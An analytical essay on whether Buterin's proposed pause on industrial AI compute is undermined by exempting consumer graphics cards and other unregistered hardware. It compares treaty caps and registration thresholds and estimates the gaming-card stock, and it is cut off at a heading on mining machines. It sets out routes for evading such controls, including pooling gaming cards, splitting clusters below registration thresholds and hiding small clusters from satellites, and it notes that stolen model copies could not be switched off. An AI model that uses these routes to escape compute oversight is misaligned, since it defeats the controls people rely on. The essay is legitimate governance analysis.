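# Does exempting consumer and idle hardware undermine a pause on industrial AI compute?

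## The proposed pause and the hardware it leaves out

Companies build the most capable AI systems in data centres, on tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. Some proposals for slowing AI down in an emergency target those chips, because they are physical objects, few firms make them and large clusters are hard to hide. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed preparing the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years.

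This soft pause would apply to industrial compute, the AI chips that operators run in large data-centre clusters. It would not cover consumer hardware, the graphics cards, PCs, consoles and phones that individuals buy. Critics argue that people could keep training AI by linking those devices over the internet with old cryptocurrency-mining rigs and clusters too small to register. Exempt hardware is any hardware that a pause leaves unregistered, and leakage is AI development that continues on it during the pause.

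### Buterin's proposal

The pause belongs to a wider programme that Buterin calls d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, and that spread power. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its size, and that some technologies can reduce the harm that others do. He already doubted that anybody could police small machines, writing that only a world government could find and stop every small group working on individual graphics cards, and that without one somebody would eventually build a superintelligent AI.

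Buterin initially had no specific plan for slowing dangerous AI down. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) responded to the criticism he found most compelling, from people working on AI safety, that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, too soon for defensive technology to mature. He first proposed legal liability, mainly for users of AI but also for the companies that develop and deploy it, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. He would favour the pause only if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

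He describes two ways to build the capability. The simpler one, taken from existing proposals, is to make owners register their hardware and to verify its location. In the more advanced one, manufacturers would fit new industrial AI hardware with a trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives three signatures a week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same three signatures would unlock every such chip in the world, so nobody could keep one company's or one army's cluster running while the rest were shut down. As an extra check, the chips could require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain.

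Since the chips need all three signatures, any one of the bodies could start a pause by withholding its own. The lock would apply only to chips made after the rule takes effect. For some years, then, a pause would depend on registration and inspection for all hardware already in service, and an unregistered older cluster would work as before.

One critic called the whole plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin replied, according to Coinlive, that the task is daunting but easier than other kinds of pause. He argued that the critical decisions come before the dangerous period begins, and that a defector would have to spend months manufacturing new hardware, whereas under other schemes it could secretly flip a few switches. This is a good answer for locked chips, but it doesn't address gaming cards, which have no lock and are already in their owners' hands.

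### Why he spares consumer devices

Buterin's main reason for the exemption is political. A pause covering every processor would need spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops and harsh measures against small countries, an effort he calls dystopian. Aiming for 90–99% coverage avoids this. He also wants the exemption to last. The scheme would require covered devices to go online every week for a signature, and he sees this inconvenience as a safeguard because it would turn people against extending the scheme to home computers.

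He also argues that a partial cut would be enough. Across several generations of AI, he argues, quality has depended heavily on the amount of compute available, especially early in a new paradigm. Reducing compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could therefore decide whether people stop a runaway AI in a fast-moving struggle. He prefers to restrict hardware partly because he thinks rules based on training cost become outdated quickly. California's SB-1047 bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its v3 model, which he rates as state of the art, for about $6 million. This example slightly complicates his case, because if good models keep getting cheaper to train, the hardware a pause leaves running becomes more useful.

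Buterin's target is also ambiguous, because "worldwide available compute" could mean all computing power or only the AI data-centre kind. If it means all computing power, shutting down every industrial chip and nothing else would achieve a 90% cut only if exempt hardware made up no more than a tenth of the world total, and a 99% cut only if it made up no more than a hundredth. Buterin gives no count of that hardware. He also doesn't say where "industrial" begins, whereas rival treaty proposals specify a cluster size.

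He writes that liability and the hardware pause both have holes and are "only temporary stopgaps", since a laptop will probably be able to do within five years what now takes a supercomputer. The pause would give people time to build defences against hacking, engineered disease and manipulation, and he thinks one year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency.

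### The December 2025 restatement

Buterin returned to the idea on 17 December 2025, after the US senator Bernie Sanders called for "a moratorium on the construction of data centers" behind what Sanders described as an unregulated sprint. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* reprinted Sanders's statement. *Vitalik*, by the crypto-news editor energys@Brenda (2026), reproduces Buterin's response on X, a short list of arguments for and against the moratorium. Buterin wrote that slowing down is good, but that a "pause button" would be more useful, with the same figures as in January of 90–99% of compute for one to two years, at a later and more critical moment. He also credited the proposal with opening a discussion about distinguishing between kinds of hardware. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) gives the two kinds as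 "super-large clusters" and consumer-grade AI hardware.

Some of the press presented this as a quarrel. Basu, in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, reported that Buterin disagreed with Sanders, although two of the three arguments in the reproduced text support the senator. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions to Cut AI Energy Use* (2025) credited Buterin with warning that companies might evade limits by splitting up their data centres, moving them to lenient countries or turning ordinary consumer hardware into hidden supercomputers. The last example bears directly on the exemption, but it may be the reporter's own. The account by energys@Brenda also has Buterin objecting that a moratorium would be easy to get around, but it does not list consumer hardware among the ways of doing so.

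A moratorium on construction would stop growth but leave today's data centres running, whereas Buterin's button would let growth continue until an emergency and then switch most machines off. Sen. Bernie Sanders has since moved from statements to bills. His office announced the data-centre bill in March 2026 (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), and there is now a separate Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development itself (danielms, 2026, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*).

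Buterin still prefers to spread power. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he attacks the plan in which safety-minded companies race to build dangerous AI first so that they have time to make it safe. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) summarises his alternative as public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Public access makes leakage easier, because a group with a pool of gaming cards can download a strong model instead of starting from nothing.

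### What training demands of hardware

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic steps whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them, sometimes trillions. Training starts with nearly random weights. The computer feeds in a batch of text, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and a formula measures how wrong the predictions were. The computer then works backwards through the steps to calculate how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. This list of numbers is called the gradient. The computer uses it to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version, a weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is its entry in the gradient and η sets the size of the step. A full run repeats this cycle tens or hundreds of thousands of times, with a new batch each time.

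One chip would take far too long to do this, so developers divide the work among many. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the weights and processes its share of the batch. Each chip computes a different gradient, and the chips must average these gradients before updating the weights, or the copies will become different models. If the model is too big for one chip, developers also split the network across chips, which must then exchange intermediate results several times within each update.

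Rough arithmetic shows why this ties training to data centres. A model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards, has a gradient that fills 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A chip in a modern AI cluster with a 400-gigabit-per-second link to other servers can send that in 0.4 seconds. A home connection that uploads at 100 megabits per second needs almost 27 minutes. Over 100,000 updates, the home user would spend about five years on uploading alone.

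That figure applies to the ordinary training method on an ordinary connection. Researchers have developed low-communication training to avoid it. Each node, meaning one participating machine or small cluster, trains by itself for many steps between exchanges.

### Measuring the chips

The basic unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is its FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Roughly two of the six operations go into the prediction and four into the gradient. Training the 10-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

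Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, is the usual yardstick for hardware. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same peak speed as one H100 at a stated numerical precision. Training runs don't sustain peak speed because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. The fraction of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would need nearly five years for the example above, and a thousand would need less than two days.

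Memory limits what a chip can work on. In a standard training setup, the chip stores the weights, the gradient and several running records, which together take about 16 bytes per weight. The example model therefore needs 160 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. Bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory or between chips.

The table compares an H100 with two gaming cards from Nvidia's 40 series. The RTX 4090 was the fastest card in the series at its launch, and the RTX 4060 is a much cheaper card of the kind ordinary players buy. The speeds, memory sizes and bandwidths come from Nvidia's published specifications, and the last two rows are calculated from them. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit running totals, a common setting for training.

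| | H100 (SXM version) | RTX 4090 | RTX 4060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | 989 | 165 | about 30 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 24 | 8 |
| Bandwidth to own memory, gigabytes per second | 3,350 | 1,008 | 272 |
| Dedicated link to neighbouring chips | 900 gigabytes per second, both directions together | none | none |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | about 1/6 | about 1/33 |
| Largest model at 16 bytes per weight | 5 billion weights | 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion |

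Six RTX 4090s, the expensive gaming cards, match the speed of one H100. If the running totals are also in 16 bits, which is less accurate, the RTX 4090 runs twice as fast and three are enough. Six cards have 144 gigabytes of memory in total, compared with the H100's 80.

But this memory is split across six cards. Inside a server, an H100 can send data to its neighbours at 450 gigabytes per second. If the six gaming cards are in six homes, each sends data at the speed of its owner's broadband, which on the 100-megabit line from the earlier example is 36,000 times slower. H100-equivalents don't measure connection speed, so a total in that unit is the most that a scattered collection of cards could do, and in training the cards would do less.

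Whether the exemption defeats the pause depends on three quantities: how much exempt hardware exists, how much of it could be used for training, and how much leakage the pause can absorb. The second is smaller than the first because owners must consent and may want payment, many cards have too little memory, and slow links waste some of the remaining capacity. The third depends on where the cut falls in Buterin's range, since a 90% cut allows ten times as much computing to continue as a 99% cut. A pool of gaming cards equal to 0.5% of the world's pre-pause compute would use up 5% of what a 90% cut allows, but half of what a 99% cut allows.

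## The arguments for and against exempting consumer hardware

### The case for the exemption

People can defend the exemption without claiming that gaming cards are useless for training. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The capability of an AI system depends heavily on how much compute its developers have.
2. A small number of companies own most of the world's AI compute.
3. Cutting that compute by a factor of 10 to 100 would slow AI down usefully, even if some training continued on other machines.
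4. Controlling everyone's devices would be oppressive.
5. A pause should therefore cover industrial compute and leave consumer hardware alone.

The first premise is fairly safe. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, describes compute as necessary for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and estimates that the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) reviewed the methods for training over slow connections. They still expect compute to matter, because these methods change where the chips can be but developers need just as many. They also expect the biggest cloud companies to stay ahead of volunteers, because the companies can adopt any improvement the volunteers discover.

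That last point is less reassuring during a pause, because Kryś and colleagues compare volunteers with companies that are free to train. If a pause switched off the companies' clusters, volunteers would only have to beat the best models finished before the pause began.

For the second premise, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. This suggests that a government could reach most industrial compute through known firms. But the count leaves out gaming cards, so it can't show how much usable compute a pause would miss.

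The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and whether that premise holds depends on the purpose of the pause. The fourth has support even among people who want much stricter rules than Buterin does. Metering consumer hardware would also be difficult in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that chips able to meter their own work still need research. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for enough of them to come into use. Gaming cards that people already own would have no meter.

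### The case against it

The critics' argument is shorter:

1. Training a dangerous AI may take less compute than the leading companies use today.
2. People can combine exempt machines into a pool big enough for such training.
3. A pause on industrial compute gives them a reason to do so.
4. A pause that exempts those machines may therefore fail to prevent dangerous training.

Nobody can currently settle the first premise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. In a post about limits on training, its researchers write that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that could do AI research by itself. Developers can forecast how a model's prediction error will fall as compute grows, but not which abilities a model with a given error will have. Their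 forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

One commenter on MIRI's post thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough. A single RTX 4090 running at peak speed could perform that many operations in a week. If the guess is right, the exemption hardly matters, because no government could police training at that scale. The commenter concludes that plans shouldn't depend on such policing. The critics' argument is therefore strongest if dangerous training takes more compute than one owner has but no more than a pool of owners could supply.

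The second premise covers two activities that Kryś and colleagues distinguish. In distributed training, one organisation links its own data centres, usually because no single site can get enough electricity. In decentralised training, many owners contribute machines over the internet and no central body coordinates them. Both rely on low-communication training. Under a pause, an organisation that links its data centres is running industrial compute and can be ordered to stop, but a fully decentralised pool would have no owner to order and no off switch. By mid-2025, no project had achieved full decentralisation.

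An evader could also split data-centre chips among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that linked clusters, each too small to register under MIRI's proposed treaty, could together train a model above the treaty's cap. Those clusters contain data-centre chips, so the result is only indirect evidence about gaming cards.

Some people accept the critics' second premise and welcome it. The company Pluralis develops methods for training on pools of consumer hardware. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, described the company's goal as an open, uncensored and publicly owned competitor to the large AI firms. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) notes that governments can regulate AI through compute because it is concentrated and easy to detect, and presents training on consumer machines as an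 attack on that bottleneck.

Long concedes that volunteers alone have never assembled much computing power. The largest volunteer computing project peaked in 2020 at less than a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. Payment attracts far more hardware. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2022. Their machines can't train neural networks, so this figure is only evidence of how much hardware people will run if somebody pays them. Still, a large pool would probably need a funder as well as enthusiasts.

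Rahman points out that training across many small sites costs more than training in one place. Developers therefore have little reason to pool hardware today, but they might if the law stopped them from using a large cluster. A pause would also make slow training more worthwhile. At the current pace of progress, Rahman calculates, a run should last no more than about four and a half months, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will overtake a longer one. If a treaty slowed all three kinds of progress, the limit could rise to about two years, and a pool that is too slow to compete now might be fast enough.

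### MIRI's training cap and registration threshold

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI to address these worries, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, while smaller runs would need no approval. Owners of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to declare them and keep them in facilities open to inspectors.

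The cap is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI considered close to the state of the art in August 2025. They didn't expect models trained below the cap to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They expected a treaty to take another year or two to come into force, by which time the same compute would produce a more capable model. They admit that the number is a gamble, and compare the choice to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

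The registration threshold follows partly from the cap. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues also wanted a limit that ordinary people wouldn't cross by accident, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A much lower threshold would be hard to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. MIRI's researchers concede that even clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

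Two years is a weak barrier in a halt that might last for decades. The owner of 16 H100s could leave them running, though MIRI's researchers think somebody might notice such a long run. The draft also sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that existed before the treaty. The same 16 chips would reach it in about 73 days. Since anyone can already download strong open models, people using a pool of exempt hardware would probably break this limit first.

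Scher and colleagues don't exempt consumer hardware as a category. They see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so they set a threshold on total capacity and count machines as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is about 96 RTX 4090s. A hundred gamers could each keep a card, but if they pooled the cards to train a model, they would be running an undeclared cluster. The draft therefore already forbids the pooling that critics of Buterin's exemption fear. This rule would be hard to enforce, because governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and a single RTX 4090 is far below that.

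Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a very similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same cap and the same threshold, which they describe in a note as twice the limit the book calls clearly safe. They would also restrict research into training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". Scher and colleagues narrow this restriction to decentralised methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and to methods designed to evade the thresholds.

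Both drafts would thus let owners keep their gaming cards and aim to stop the research that would make those cards dangerous. Scher and colleagues regard stopping the research as essential. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and conclude that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the research continued. Buterin's pause is much shorter, so it needs a research ban less.

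### How small a cluster inspectors can find

Registration works only if somebody can find the owners who don't register. In a paper on enforcement, Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide the work into keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden ones. They ask at what cluster size each task becomes impossible, and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their summary of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as dangerous training takes more hardware than that.

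A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a fairly small building, so its large cooling equipment looks out of place in satellite images. At 1,000, the owner can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, the cluster fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners actively conceal them.

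The analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, but it is still relevant to the exemption. At the speed assumed in MIRI's two-year calculation, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would exceed the treaty's cap in about 28 hours. Anyone with access to that many data-centre chips would have no reason to use gaming cards. The exemption matters more for people who cannot get industrial chips. If they pooled consumer cards, satellites could not detect the pool at any size, because it would have no dedicated building.

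How much computing such a pool would have to do also depends on which cap applies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" aimed at large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare its cap with those in MIRI's draft and in two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last two cluster sizes in the table are conversions from FLOP/s.

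| Proposal | Cap on one training run, FLOP | Cluster size at which monitoring or licensing begins |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | about 100 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | about 1,000 H100-equivalents |

The highest caps are 1,000 times the lowest. A pool of gaming cards could break MIRI's cap and still be nowhere near Aguirre's.

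### Two standards of failure

The two sides also disagree about when a pause has failed. Buterin uses a relative standard, under which his pause fails only if leakage replaces much of the compute it removed. If a pause cut the world's compute by 99% and leakage added back 1% of the original total, the world would have 2% of its former compute instead of 1%. The reduction would be 50-fold instead of 100-fold, but AI developers would still have far less compute than before.

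Scher and colleagues apply an absolute standard. They argue that a treaty must cover existing AI chips as well as new ones because controlling a large share isn't enough when "there is still a large absolute number of them". By this standard, a pause fails if one training run exceeds the cap, even if that run uses a tiny fraction of the compute that the pause switched off. A pool of hardware exceeds the cap when its peak speed multiplied by its utilisation and running time is more than the permitted FLOP.

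The length of a run makes a large difference. If a pool stays the same size, its leakage as a share of world compute stays constant, but the FLOP in a single run keep adding up. A pool that gets a tenth of the way to the cap in one year will reach it in ten. Exempting the same gaming cards could therefore be tolerable in Buterin's one- or two-year pause but undermine a halt that lasts for decades.

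The relative standard suits a pause meant to gain time, as Buterin's is, because a model that trains slowly on gaming cards uses up only some of that time. Rahman similarly accepts that MIRI's treaty would in practice slow progress rather than stop it completely, but argues that this would still give safety researchers more time.

If the purpose is to prevent superintelligence altogether, the standard has to be absolute, because one success would defeat it. But a training run could pass the cap without creating a superintelligence. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's researchers didn't think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense. They chose a low cap as a precaution. If a pool of gaming cards passed it, the treaty would have failed by its own rule and lost some of its safety margin. The danger to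 the world would depend on the algorithms and on how far above the cap the pool could go.

MIRI's researchers mention another possible aim, stopping anyone from training a model better than those that existed before the agreement. Someone worried about job losses might want this, since even small improvements could put people out of work. The standard is again absolute, but here the pool has a known target, the best existing model. Beating it is much harder than passing 10²⁴ FLOP from scratch, though a downloaded model would again give the pool a head start.

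Buterin's emergency fits neither standard neatly, because an AI may already be out of control by the time anyone presses the button. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting that long because, once a dangerous AI exists, governments have to stop people from running it as well as from training its successors, which takes more invasive controls. They also note that, with the algorithms of 2025, running a model needs much less bandwidth between chips than training one, so exempt hardware is better suited to running models than to training them. However, Kryś and colleagues point out that running a powerful model at large scale still takes specialised chips, which mostly sit in central clusters. A few stolen copies on home computers could do far less than a full data centre, but a pause that exempts those computers would provide no way to switch the copies off.

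## Hardware counts: how much consumer, mining and idle equipment exists

Nobody keeps a register of the world's graphics cards, so estimates of exempt hardware have to start from sales figures and user surveys. Industrial chips are easier to count because a handful of companies design nearly all of them.

### The industrial stock

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is an open database of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The group builds it from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press coverage. At the start of 2026, the total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling.

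The stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Extrapolating that rate through 2026 gives about 45 million H100-equivalents by December. Most of Epoch AI's individual estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The database includes chips that have been delivered but not yet switched on, and it doesn't subtract retired chips. Retirements make little difference at this growth rate, because about nine-tenths of the stock is less than two years old.

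### How many gaming cards people own

Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, tracks shipments of add-in boards, the separate graphics cards that fit into desktop PCs. Its *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) reports shipments of 44.8 million cards in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments were lower in 2024, at 8.7 million in the first quarter and 9.5 million in the second, according to the firm's figures in TechPowerUp (2024), and 8.1 million in the third, according to its *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024). If shipments in the last quarter of 2024 were similar to those in the third, manufacturers shipped about 114 million cards between January 2024 and September 2026, or slightly over 40 million a year.

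Sales figures don't show how many older cards people have thrown away. Jon Peddie Research forecasts the number in use, but its forecasts change a lot. In December 2024 it expected 119 million cards in use at the end of 2028. Nine months later, its *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025) forecast 163 million for the same date. Its *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026) forecasts 193 million by 2030, even though the firm expects yearly sales to shrink.

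The simplest alternative is to assume a lifetime. At 40 million cards a year, the world has 120 million desktop cards if owners keep them for three years, 160 million if they keep them for four and 240 million if they keep them for six. Some retired cards still work, and a pool could use them as easily as cards in gaming PCs.

These figures leave out gaming laptops, whose graphics chips are soldered in. Laptops matter more than they used to, and Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* says they are sustaining the market. In the September 2026 survey of users of Steam, the largest PC game store, about one machine had a graphics chip labelled as a laptop model for every five with a separate desktop card. Adding laptops in that proportion raises the four-year figure to about 190 million and the six-year figure to nearly 290 million.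 Nvidia has long put the number of people who play on its GeForce chips at over 200 million, which fits the four-year figure reasonably well, although Nvidia counts players, some of whom own two machines or share one.

### Which cards they are

The Steam survey is the best public evidence on which graphics chips people own. Each month Valve, which runs the Steam store, invites a sample of users to let its software record their hardware. The results list the share of each common graphics chip, including for November 2025 (Valve, 2025) and September 2026 (Valve, 2026).

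Weighting each model's peak speed by its share gives an average for the whole group. Excluding graphics built into the main processor, the average is about 36 trillion FLOP/s for November 2025 and 44 trillion for September 2026, using 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit running totals. These figures are approximate because a laptop chip's speed depends on how much power the laptop's maker allows it.

The rise is partly a sampling artifact. In September the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese jumped by 7.4 percentage points, to 31.4%. The RTX 5070, a fairly fast card, rose from 3.6% of machines to 5.9% in the same month. HardverFokusz.hu reported in *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) that it was back at 3.7% by November 2026, though still the most common card. The amount of main memory in surveyed machines also jumped in September, and Hunt, in *Steam's September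 hardware survey has 32GB RAM beating 16GB despite sky-high prices* (2026), doubted that so many people had suddenly bought more. An average of 40 trillion FLOP/s per gaming card is a sensible compromise, and at that speed 25 cards match one H100.

Individual cards vary widely around the average. Cards known to have at least 16 gigabytes of memory make up about an eighth of the separate graphics chips in the September list, but about a third of the total speed. If 200 million separate graphics chips exist and Steam's proportions hold for all of them, people own about 1.6 million RTX 4090s and 0.9 million of the newer RTX 5090s. Together, those two models would amount to nearly half a million H100-equivalents.

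A count of cards with large memories would also be useful, but memory sizes are the survey's least reliable data. The table gives the share of surveyed machines with each of four common memory sizes.

| Graphics memory | November 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 33.4% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 19.2% | not reported here | 13.1% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 8.1% | 25.9% | 27.2% | 17.1% |
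| 24 GB | 2.2% | not reported here | 5.5% | 2.3% |

In July, 16 GB became the most common VRAM size on Steam for the first time. PCGamesN's *16GB VRAM now Steam's most common spec* (2026) took this as a sign that gamers were buying expensive cards. TweakTown's *More PC gamers are using GPUs with 16GB of VRAM than 8GB* (2026) attributed part of the change to better detection of AMD's Radeon cards. Neither explanation seems large enough to account for the share tripling in eight months. Valve also admitted in February that its software misreported the memory of some cards, according to 3DTested.

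HotHardware offered a better explanation: the 16 GB group probably includes machines without a separate graphics card, whose built-in graphics borrow from main memory. The list of models supports this. In September, cards that always have 16 GB or more were in about 10% of machines. Three more models come in both 8 GB and 16 GB versions, and counting all of them as 16 GB raises the figure to about 17%. Yet 37% of surveyed machines reported at least 16 GB. Cards too rare for the list may explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

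So perhaps 25 to 45 million of the 200 million separate graphics chips have at least 16 GB of memory. This may be too high, because Steam's survey samples people who play games. An office PC with an old graphics card is unlikely to be included, and its card is probably slower and has less memory than a gamer's.

### The total, and how precision changes it

The low case in the next table assumes that cards last three years, leaves out laptops and treats every card as being as fast as an RTX 4060. The high case assumes that they last six years, includes laptops and uses the September survey's average speed. All three cases use 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit running totals.

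| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate graphics chips in use | 120 million | 200 million | 300 million |
| Average peak speed, trillion FLOP/s | 30 | 40 | 44 |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 3.6 million | 8 million | 13 million |
| Compared with 15 million industrial (start of 2026) | 24% | 54% | 89% |
| Compared with 45 million industrial (extrapolated to December 2026) | 8% | 18% | 30% |

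Gaming cards have a lot of computing power in theory. Their combined peak speed was about half that of the world's AI chips at the start of 2026, and may still have been nearly a fifth in December. The ratio is falling because the stock of AI chips is growing much faster than the number of gaming cards.

Switching off every industrial chip in December 2026 would leave about 7% of the world's computing power running in the low case, 15% in the middle case and 23% in the high case. If Buterin's target covers all computing power, only the low case reaches a 90% cut, and none comes close to 99%. A 99% cut that spares home computers is therefore possible only if the target refers to AI data-centre compute.

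The numerical precision used to calculate these totals matters about as much as the number of cards. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by peak 8-bit speed, using either integers or floating-point numbers. Its industrial total would hardly change at 16 bits, because most AI chips, like the H100, run about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. Gaming cards differ because keeping running totals in 32 bits halves their speed but not the H100's.

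| Measure of peak speed | H100, trillion operations per second | RTX 4090, trillion operations per second | Average gaming card, H100-equivalents | 200 million cards, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, with 32-bit running totals | 989 | 165 | 0.04 | 8 million |
| 8-bit, by Epoch's definition | 1,979 | 661 | about 0.07 | 14 million |
| 32-bit, without the matrix units | 67 | 83 | about 0.29 | 57 million |

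Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic speed is a misleading way to compare gaming cards with AI chips, because an H100 gets most of its speed from special units for multiplying matrices, which that arithmetic doesn't use. By this measure, an RTX 4090 is faster than an H100, and the world's gaming cards together easily outperform all its AI chips. Using the general-purpose speeds advertised for gaming cards to compare the two overstates the exempt stock about sevenfold.

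The 8-bit figure is harder to dismiss, since Epoch AI understands that large AI companies now often train with 8-bit numbers. But the 661 trillion in the table requires integers or low-precision running totals. With 8-bit floating-point numbers and 32-bit totals, the RTX 4090 has a sixth of an H100's speed, the same as at 16 bits. Cards from Nvidia's 30 series and earlier can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. For training, 8 million is the fairer middle figure, though a pool might reach 14 million if its programmers found a way to train with less precise totals.

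All of these totals are peak speeds, so they are upper limits on what the cards could do in training.

### The memory shortage of 2026

AI companies have bought so much memory that little is left for anyone else, and this has begun to slow the growth of the consumer stock. Sales of graphics cards usually rise in the third quarter, by 13.6% on average over the past ten years. In 2026 they fell by 9.9%, according to Peddie's *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (2026). Some of the fall came from buyers rushing to get cards before prices rose further, which had helped bring second-quarter sales to 12.5 million.

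The firm now expects yearly sales to fall to 33.6 million by 2028, a quarter below the 2025 level. Peddie also suggests that manufacturers may stop increasing memory with each new generation of cards, or change which sizes they sell. This could limit training more than the fall in sales, because a new card with 8 GB is fast but can hold only a small model.

The shortage slows the growth of the exempt stock without shrinking it much. If the average new card performs like an RTX 5060 Ti, at about a twentieth of an H100, sales in 2025 added a little over 2 million H100-equivalents, and the lower sales forecast for 2028 would add about 1.7 million. Some of those cards replace older ones, but high prices also give people a reason to keep their old cards, so fewer leave the stock each year. The industrial stock grew by roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 if it kept to its earlier pace.

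A pause could reverse the shortage. If governments stopped companies from installing new AI chips, memory manufacturers would lose their best customers and would probably go back to supplying makers of PCs and graphics cards. Consumer hardware would then become cheaper while the pause gave some people a new reason to pool it.

### Old mining machines

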